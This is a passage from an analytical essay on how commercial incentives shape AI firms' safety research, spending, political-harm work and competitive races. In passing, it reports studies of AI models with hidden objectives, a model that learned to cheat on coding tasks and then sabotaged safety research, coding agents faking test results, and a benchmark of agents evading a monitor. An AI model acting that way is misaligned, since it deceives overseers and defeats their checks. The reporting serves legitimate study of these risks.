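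In AI, Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation probably played a part, but governments were also asking firms for such policies around the international AI summits at the time. Firms can also copy each other in lowering their standards, and some have since weakened their commitments to pause.

Competition of this kind works better for safety practices than for safety research. Outsiders can see whether a firm has a safety framework and embarrass it if it doesn't. But when the leader publishes safety research, rivals can still free-ride on the findings.

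The leader must also keep up with the rivals it hopes to improve. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company won't slow down on its own. Leung expected this difficulty in 2018, when she said that some companies care a lot about safety while others don't and "can get away with it."

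## What AI firms study and what they spend

If commercial incentives determine what AI firms study, their research should focus on topics that improve their products or reputations. If missions matter too, firms should also do some costly, unprofitable work. According to Premise 5, the record mostly fits the commercial explanation. Researchers have tested this mainly by counting papers, since firms publish papers but not safety budgets.

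### Eighty papers from three firms

Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They read the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They kept a paper from the server only if its first author worked at one of the three companies. They assigned each paper to the approach that fit it best. The figures below come from the corrected September 2024 edition, because faulty code had left relevant papers out of the original.

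| Approach | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | Turn a model's weights into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
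| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | Get a model to report what it has learned | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Replace today's methods with inherently safer ones | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
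| Control | Keep a model from doing damage even if it has aims its developer doesn't want | 0 | 0% |

The largest category of safety research is also the one that improves products the most. It includes both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected firms to concentrate on the methods that would benefit them soonest.

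Interpretability research fits the commercial account less well, because customers hardly notice it. It may help with hiring, since technical staff can recognize good work. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than incentives common to all three firms. If so, Anthropic's mission changed what it studied, which counts against premise 4.

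Anthropic's lead may partly reflect the search method. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, started an online discussion of the review, where Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the review had missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. The review also included some short Anthropic research updates because Anthropic called them papers, but excluded similar DeepMind blog posts.

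The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading for the same reason. DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but the search didn't pick it up.

Stein-Perlman objected more generally that counting papers ignores how good they are. A paper that gives the whole field a new method counts the same as one that nobody uses, so the table can show which areas firms worked in but not how much they contributed.

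### How the forecast turned out

Delaney and colleagues also used the three commercial motives to predict what firms would study next. They expected firms to stay largely uninterested in model organisms and in safety by design, which would take years. They were less sure about multi-agent safety, because firms were building more agents but it might remain unclear who was to blame for accidents.

The forecast looks wrong about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it, and three did. That June, OpenAI researchers reported that training a model to give bad advice on one narrow subject could make it malicious on other subjects. In November, Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks like those in its real training and then tried to sabotage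 safety research.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue such work against its commercial interests, but OpenAI's interest in it is harder to reconcile with their forecast. The incentives may have changed. By 2025, customers were using coding agents that faked test results, so studying how cheating leads to worse behavior could help a firm fix its product. If so, the failure of this forecast is not evidence against the theory behind it.

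The evidence on multi-agent safety is mixed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which argues that very capable AI might first emerge from many ordinary agents working together and proposes confining such agents to controlled markets with audits and reputation scores. But Delaney and colleagues had already named DeepMind as the firm most active on this subject, so the paper offers little evidence about whether other firms have taken it up.

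The prediction about safety by design has held up best. This approach would replace deep learning, the method behind today's models, with systems that developers could mathematically prove safe. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a layer of conventional software around a language model so that instructions hidden in an email couldn't hijack it. They borrowed the idea of a guarantee from safety by design but still used an ordinary deep learning model.

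Delaney and colleagues also expected more work on control. In June 2025, Anthropic and outside collaborators released SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a second model noticing. These examples show that firms now work on these topics, but not what share of their research goes to them.

### What firms and universities leave out

Strauss and colleagues covered more institutions and a wider range of harms. They drew their 1,178 safety papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI that the five firms and six universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this count, the firms published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

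A keyword search of titles and abstracts then found 67 company papers and 217 university papers on high-risk uses and effects of AI. These are the 4% and 6% mentioned earlier, which are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers, the comparisons below use rates, calculated from the published counts, rather than totals.

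| Area | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and audits | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Effects on behavior | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

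Firms wrote about accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, at twice the rate universities did, but they wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. Customers notice when a program doesn't run, while misinformation often harms people other than the customer. The difference between the two topics therefore supports premise 3 better than the overall figures of 4% and 6% do.

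The two groups did almost equally little research on behavior, which includes persuasion, flattery and addiction, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. None of their 22 papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

The keywords also limit what we can learn from this search. The misinformation group included spam and phishing, and the behavior group included reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the intended task. A study of how chatbots manipulate voters would appear in the behavior group only if its title or abstract used a word such as "persuasion". The published list has no terms for elections, surveillance or human rights.

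Firms devoted 16% of their papers to safety overall, compared with 12% for universities. But the safety category includes alignment work that makes models more helpful to paying customers, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that firms did more for the public. Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants of different races alike, now comes almost entirely from universities.

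Nur Ahmed and colleagues analyzed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles for *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) and found that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. The leading companies published much less on these subjects than on conventional AI, and covered a narrower range of topics than universities did. Companies' patents rarely built on this literature.

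A company can still apply other people's findings without publishing its own. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies do this. The number of studies grew from two in 2019 to 21 in 2022. At least one academic author contributed to 87% of the studies, and at least one industry author to about 20%. Most researchers interviewed practitioners or held workshops with them, and few observed the work directly, so we know less about what companies do than about what their responsible-AI staff say.

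### Is catastrophe overstudied or neglected?

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial motives and on a philosophy of existential risk, which gives great weight to unlikely disasters that could end or permanently cripple civilization. In their account, researchers who hold this philosophy see the model itself as the source of danger, because it might one day act on its own. These researchers therefore examine models before release and pay less attention to what happens when a hospital or an advertiser uses one. Strauss and colleagues say the same philosophy has encouraged firms to study models' values and even possible consciousness.

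Other critics think catastrophic risk is the neglected area. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety, and in its summer 2025 grades no company got better than a D for existential safety. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling systems far more capable than people also supports this view.

The two sides may be classifying the same papers differently. Strauss and colleagues trace alignment research to worries about existential risk, and they count methods for making models helpful as alignment. But a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions isn't mainly about catastrophe just because the field's founders feared one. Delaney and colleagues set out to count only research relevant to large-scale accidents and misuse. Even so, human feedback made up 39% of what they counted, while power-seeking, model organisms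 and control together made up 5%.

Firms could therefore be neglecting both harms to voters and catastrophic risks in favor of the model behavior that customers see. That would fit the commercial explanation well. It would also mean that moving money between catastrophic risks and present harms wouldn't solve the underlying problem.

Neither safety nor ethics research dominates the wider field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by vocabulary, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. It found that 44.6% of the papers matched only safety keywords and 45.9% matched only ethics keywords.

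Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, even though a single word from the other list was enough to classify a paper that way. The two communities apparently use largely separate vocabularies. Equal numbers of papers are not evidence of a good balance, because the right balance also depends on how bad each harm would be and how far research could reduce it.

### Is the safety share rising?

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, published up to 2025. He had a language model judge from each title whether the work concerned safety, then estimated how each firm's safety share had changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

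The decline at Anthropic may not be real. Finke suggested that the company's product teams might have begun to publish more. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the count had left out, and Finke agreed he would probably need to produce a new version. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share but does not reflect its work on general-purpose models.

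The most damaging objection was that firms rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a firm completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes 80 of the safety projects and 120 of the capability projects. Safety would make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its work. The same problem affects Strauss and colleagues' comparison, since universities have less reason to keep capability research secret. The comparison's figures of 16% and 12% may therefore make the firms look more focused on safety than they are.

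The total number of papers has also grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. One of these, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. A topic would have needed nearly three times as many papers there to keep the same share, so its share can fall even while more people than ever work on it.

Finke considered the Future of Life Institute's grades a much better measure than his own count. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the other, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

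These companies sell similar products but got very different grades, which suggests that leadership, law or company culture matters alongside the market. But the index measures transparency and governance as well as research, so a company could raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

### Staff and budgets

Headcounts would be more informative than papers if firms released them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that investment in safety jobs looked negligible beside spending on more powerful systems. The column used an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence company, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four firms had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3%.

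Glass.ai counted generously in some respects, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in programs that pay for reports of software flaws. But it probably missed employees whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but wouldn't supply their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its safety staff was materially too low because safety work was part of all its key teams.

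That defense is plausible, but it makes the headcount harder to determine. An engineer who spends a morning fixing a data leak is doing safety practice, not research. A useful headcount would separate practice from research and show how much of each person's time went to each.

Budgets show even less about safety research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its categories were computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else, with no separate figure for safety. For Anthropic, it couldn't separate out staff costs either. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That spending would include both safety experiments and attempts to make a model better at coding.

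Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and similar items, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. If the 119 people Glass.ai found cost $1 million each, they would account for a little over 1% of that. The true share could be several times higher, since Anthropic disputes the headcount and this rough estimate leaves out the computing power that safety researchers use.

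Job advertisements give some idea of where the companies are growing. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures don't show that either company hired fewer safety researchers, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and a safety team can grow while the sales team grows faster.

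Even with exact figures, we couldn't judge whether a firm spent enough, because nobody has established the right share. In the earlier catastrophe illustration, the best amount for society was $4.6 billion. That is 10% of a $46 billion research budget but 1% of a $460 billion one, even though the danger and the cost of reducing it are the same. This is one difficulty with proposals for a minimum share. A firm might also reasonably leave a topic to universities if they can study it just as well.

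### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over that period.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, so the promise would cover a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If a firm with 100 units of computing power made such a promise and acquired another 900 over the next four years, the promise would cover 20 units out of 1,000, or 2%. Even so, it was a large commitment for research with no product to sell, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously when they made it.

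Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities. He complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Days later, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

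ChatGPT may help explain why. It had been public for only seven months when OpenAI made the promise, and demand for it kept growing. A chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers at the same time, so each chip given to the team meant more forgone revenue as the company's products became more successful. Under premise 1, we would expect a firm to behave this way even if its leaders had meant what they said.

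OpenAI also lost safety researchers. Leike moved to Anthropic, which has attracted several leading researchers partly through its commitment to safety, according to Fortune (2025). In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. The risk of losing such people had evidently not persuaded OpenAI to give the team its computing power.

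In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could give safety researchers more influence over how OpenAI builds its models. It could also make their share of the computing power harder to measure, because they no longer belong to a separate organization.

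## Risks to democracy and human rights

In the earlier model of safety spending, a firm spent nothing to prevent a diffuse political harm, although society would have wanted it to spend billions. Real firms do some work on threats to elections and rights, including surveillance. Part of this work protects their own sales or reputation, but some of it has cost them money.

### Why these harms cost a firm so little

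Suppose a campaign pays an AI company $2 million to hold misleading conversations with 2 million voters, and the worse government that results costs each voter $50. The total harm is $100 million, but even a voter who could prove that a conversation had changed their vote wouldn't hire a lawyer over $50. The damage may take years to appear, and by then the company will have replaced the model.

Research that helped the company recognize and refuse such work would lose it a $2 million customer. The company's private return is therefore negative, even before counting the cost of the research.

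With surveillance, the customer is often a government. Reading people's messages used to take a lot of staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst can read 500 messages a day. An agency would need 20,000 analysts to read 10 million a day, while a model that reads each message for a tenth of a cent would do the same work for $10,000 a day. People who stay home from a protest because they think someone is watching may never learn whether an AI system read their messages, possibly because of secrecy laws.

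Some violations are easier to trace. If the police arrest a man because of a mistaken face match, he knows something went wrong and can sue. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its system. By then researchers had shown that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and protests against police violence had made selling them to the police bad for a company's reputation.

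### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework, included persuasion among four dangers to track. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated persuasion on this scale:

| Level | How persuasive the model is |
|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article |
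| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | As persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards kept the risk at medium or below. By early 2025, it rated its models as medium risk and said they were more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*.

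In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a risk category. The company would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it didn't go through them one by one.

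The definition of severity can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because the 2023 framework used a similar definition and still included it, on the grounds that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. The other new criteria may have mattered more, since a gradual loss of trust in elections is neither immediate nor clearly impossible to remedy. A manipulated election might also cause no deaths and no measurable economic loss. OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude the harms that cost a firm least, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

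OpenAI had a reasonable argument for handling persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. It said many of the problems needed solutions across society, and it supported technical standards and state laws for identifying AI-generated content. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would rely on the Model Spec as well as the limits on campaigning and the misuse investigations mentioned earlier. Turning away campaigns costs it some sales. The old scale for persuasion was also hard to use, because it is unclear how to test whether a model is as persuasive as someone who can change public opinion across a country.

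Outside reactions were mixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers he was glad to see an update but accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, Fortune (2025) reported. His complaint concerned tests of modified models, not persuasion. The main objection in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* was that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". OpenAI promised to work out how dangers in that category might cause harm, develop better tests for them and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It made no such promise for persuasion, although it said it would continue to study it.

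Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Both companies sell chatbots to the public, so commercial incentives don't fully determine which risks a firm tracks.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and new concerns about cyberattacks (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On October 29 it reorganized the Model Spec around five values. One of them, human agency, includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully follow the new version (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

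### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes largely from outside AI companies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the study.

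In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
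|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. In the second experiment, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. The last row compares them with AI in that experiment only.

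AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI then did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

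In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. A firm that relied on users' ratings would therefore consider a very persuasive system a good product, even if it told people false things.

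The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. These results make lasting mass conversion less likely, though a campaign needs the effect to last only until election day. A campaign would also have to get voters to chat with its AI for 14 minutes, which paid volunteers do more readily than other people. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

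Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals and, if the claims are true, leave citizens better informed. It could also give power to the firms that build the models, because they can decide which positions the models argue for. A firm has little commercial reason to study this risk because it would be the one gaining power.

### Facebook's civic integrity team

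Meta, then called Facebook, once had a Civic Integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, that worked on harm to elections. According to Time, the team had about 300 people, and its members took an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's."

In August 2020, Facebook data scientists warned executives that misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the platform's leading political Groups. One group of 58,000 members had "enthusiastic calls for violence every day." Another claimed to be run by Trump supporters, but Albanians operated it for money. Election Law Blog quotes these findings from a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents. Groups were important to Facebook's business, and the company had advertised them during that year's Super Bowl, according to an article in the record of a U.S. Congress (2023) hearing.

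Facebook acted on some of the warnings. It banned several prominent groups before the election and took steps to slow the growth of others. Facebook (2020) reports that it also removed covert influence networks and gave campaigns and election officials extra protection against hacking. Facebook and former members of its civic team both say the team fixed some of the platform's problems.

Facebook promised to stop recommending political groups but partly failed because of a simple delay. The Markup (2021) found in leaked work logs that Facebook updated its list of political groups immediately, but some of its recommendation systems didn't receive the new list for 24 to 48 hours. Facebook started investigating the day The Markup published an article about the failure, and the issue reached Mark Zuckerberg. The company already knew enough to prevent this, so it was a failure of safety practice.

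In early December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook broke up the team. Fortune (2021), citing documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that Facebook had also removed many of its election safeguards by the middle of the month. Groups claiming that Joe Biden had stolen the election kept growing. After the January 6 attack on the Capitol, an internal analysis concluded that "early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network."

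Facebook said it had moved the staff to other teams to spread their expertise. Former employees told reporters that managers had grown tired of the team's criticism (Nieman Lab). Haugen said staff might drop a long-term improvement if it couldn't show results within three to six months (BNN Bloomberg), as we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of measurable work. These accounts come from critics and former staff, but the timing gives them some support, because the company kept the team during an election that drew worldwide attention and dissolved it soon afterwards. In 2022, while its profits were falling, the company also cut a team that looked for ethical problems in its products (Taylor, 2022).

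It is harder to say how much political harm Facebook caused. For three months around the 2020 election, Meta let outside academics change what some users saw. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the changes affected what people read and how much they used the platform, but did not noticeably affect their political attitudes. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presented the results as further evidence that key features of its platforms were not to blame. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press replied that they had never called Facebook the main source of political discord.

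An experiment of this kind can miss harms that develop slowly or spread through a network. Changing one person's feed for three months doesn't change what their friends have been reading for years. Meta's conclusion may be right, but a firm also benefits when harm is this hard to measure.

### What the UN asks of companies

The *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on companies to look for harm to people who may never buy anything from them. Under the principles, which aren't legally binding, governments must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and victims need access to a remedy.

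The main task for companies is human rights due diligence. A company should find out whose rights its business might harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it publicly. It should assess the danger to those people as well as to itself, and consult them where it can. The duty also covers harm that a customer causes with the company's product. If a company can't deal with every problem at once, it should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right.

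This test is broader than OpenAI's. Secretly reading millions of people's messages could count as severe even if nobody died and the economy grew. A firm selling a model to a police force would have to ask who the police planned to watch, talk to groups that represented those people, limit the use by contract and check that the police complied. If the police refused, the firm might have to give up the sale.

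Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how hard it can be for a company to check how customers use its technology. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened another review and in September cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It had not examined the recordings because it protects customers' privacy, so it depended on journalists for information about the Palestinians recorded, who were not its customers.

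Companies differ in how much they publish about their effects on human rights. Microsoft and Meta have regularly issued human rights reports. In 2018, Facebook published an independent assessment of its role in Myanmar and agreed that it hadn't done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Google has commissioned outside assessments of particular products, including a face-recognition tool. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on what their models can do, but neither appears to have released a comparable company-wide human rights assessment by the end of 2025. Testing a model can show that it is good at identifying people, but not which governments plan to use it or on whom.

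Ranking Digital Rights, a research program that evaluates technology companies on privacy, free expression and governance, scored all 14 companies in its 2022 ranking below 60%. The ranking predates ChatGPT and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is better evidence about older platform companies than about newer AI companies. Companies can also abandon commitments they have already made. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it still promised to respect widely accepted principles of human rights.

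### Work that firms do without an obvious buyer

Firms do more to counter political harm than their few papers on misinformation suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on influence operations they have found and stopped on their services. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, described covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. This work protects people outside the firm, but it is fairly cheap, since banning a few propagandists costs little revenue and brings good publicity. The reports also cover only the operations that the firms detected.

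Both companies test their models for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic gave six models paired requests from opposing political sides and scored how evenly they responded. The scores included 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. An Anthropic model graded the responses, though the company published its method so others could check it.

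Tests of political neutrality have a clear private return, because users can see when a chatbot insults their party, and an American executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy politically neutral models. But a model could get a perfect score on these tests even if it wrote equally misleading messages for both sides.

Research on AI's broader effects on society is better evidence against premise 4. Anthropic has a team that studies the social effects of its models. In 2024 it reported that the company's most capable model wrote arguments that were about as persuasive as those written by people. The study drew attention to a danger in Anthropic's own product and gave the company little to sell.

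### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked money in its dispute with the Pentagon to limit what a customer could do to third parties. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its work.

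The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon's use of this law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The other law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under that law by two votes to one.

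Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorized. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate". The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

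The Pentagon's position has some merit. Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and a commander needs to know whether a system will work. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide how an army may lawfully fight. But a law can permit surveillance that violates people's rights. Under the UN principles, companies should therefore respect human rights even where national law requires less. The same principles give governments a duty to protect people's rights, but in this case a government punished a company for trying to limit surveillance.

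After the ruling, any firm that builds such limits into a model knows that the Pentagon may exclude it for doing so, however good its reasons, and that a rival such as Google, which has its own Pentagon deal, may take the work. Research on how to detect and block mass surveillance by a government customer would make Anthropic's restrictions more effective, but would also give the Pentagon more reason to buy from someone else.

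## Catastrophic risks and competition between firms

A catastrophe would harm an AI firm far more than a manipulated election would. It could destroy the business and kill its owners and managers. Firms also study the danger openly. Their safety frameworks mostly cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and several of their chief executives have publicly warned of disaster. In the earlier catastrophe example, a firm with $1 trillion to lose and no competitors spent half of what society would want. But when firms compete to build the most capable system, each may spend less on safety than even its own potential losses would justify.

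### Early versions of the race argument

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of teams racing to build powerful AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) built on that model. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Let s be the chance that the winner's precautions prevent a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

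Suppose the leading team has a head start of Δ. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win a prize worth about s − Δ instead of accepting a rival's victory worth (1 − e)·s. The leader can prevent this only by keeping

s ≤ Δ/e

If the leader's head start is 0.2 and it places no value on a rival's victory (e = 1), it takes only enough precautions to have a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), that chance would be 40%. A bigger lead also raises the chance.

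Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this kind of reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that customers, courts and regulators give a company reasons to be careful. But extra testing takes time, and a company that does it may lose the advantage of being first. No company would therefore want to be the only careful one, even though all of them might prefer everyone to be careful.

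"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) argues that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other and have much to gain from joint caution. It also helps if a careful company loses little when others cheat, if cheating brings little advantage, and if everyone suffers when all of them cheat. The last condition clearly holds for catastrophic risks, which threaten every company. But in a market where the winner takes most of the profit, a careful company can lose a lot when others cheat, and cheating can bring a large advantage.

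### When firms race at an expected loss

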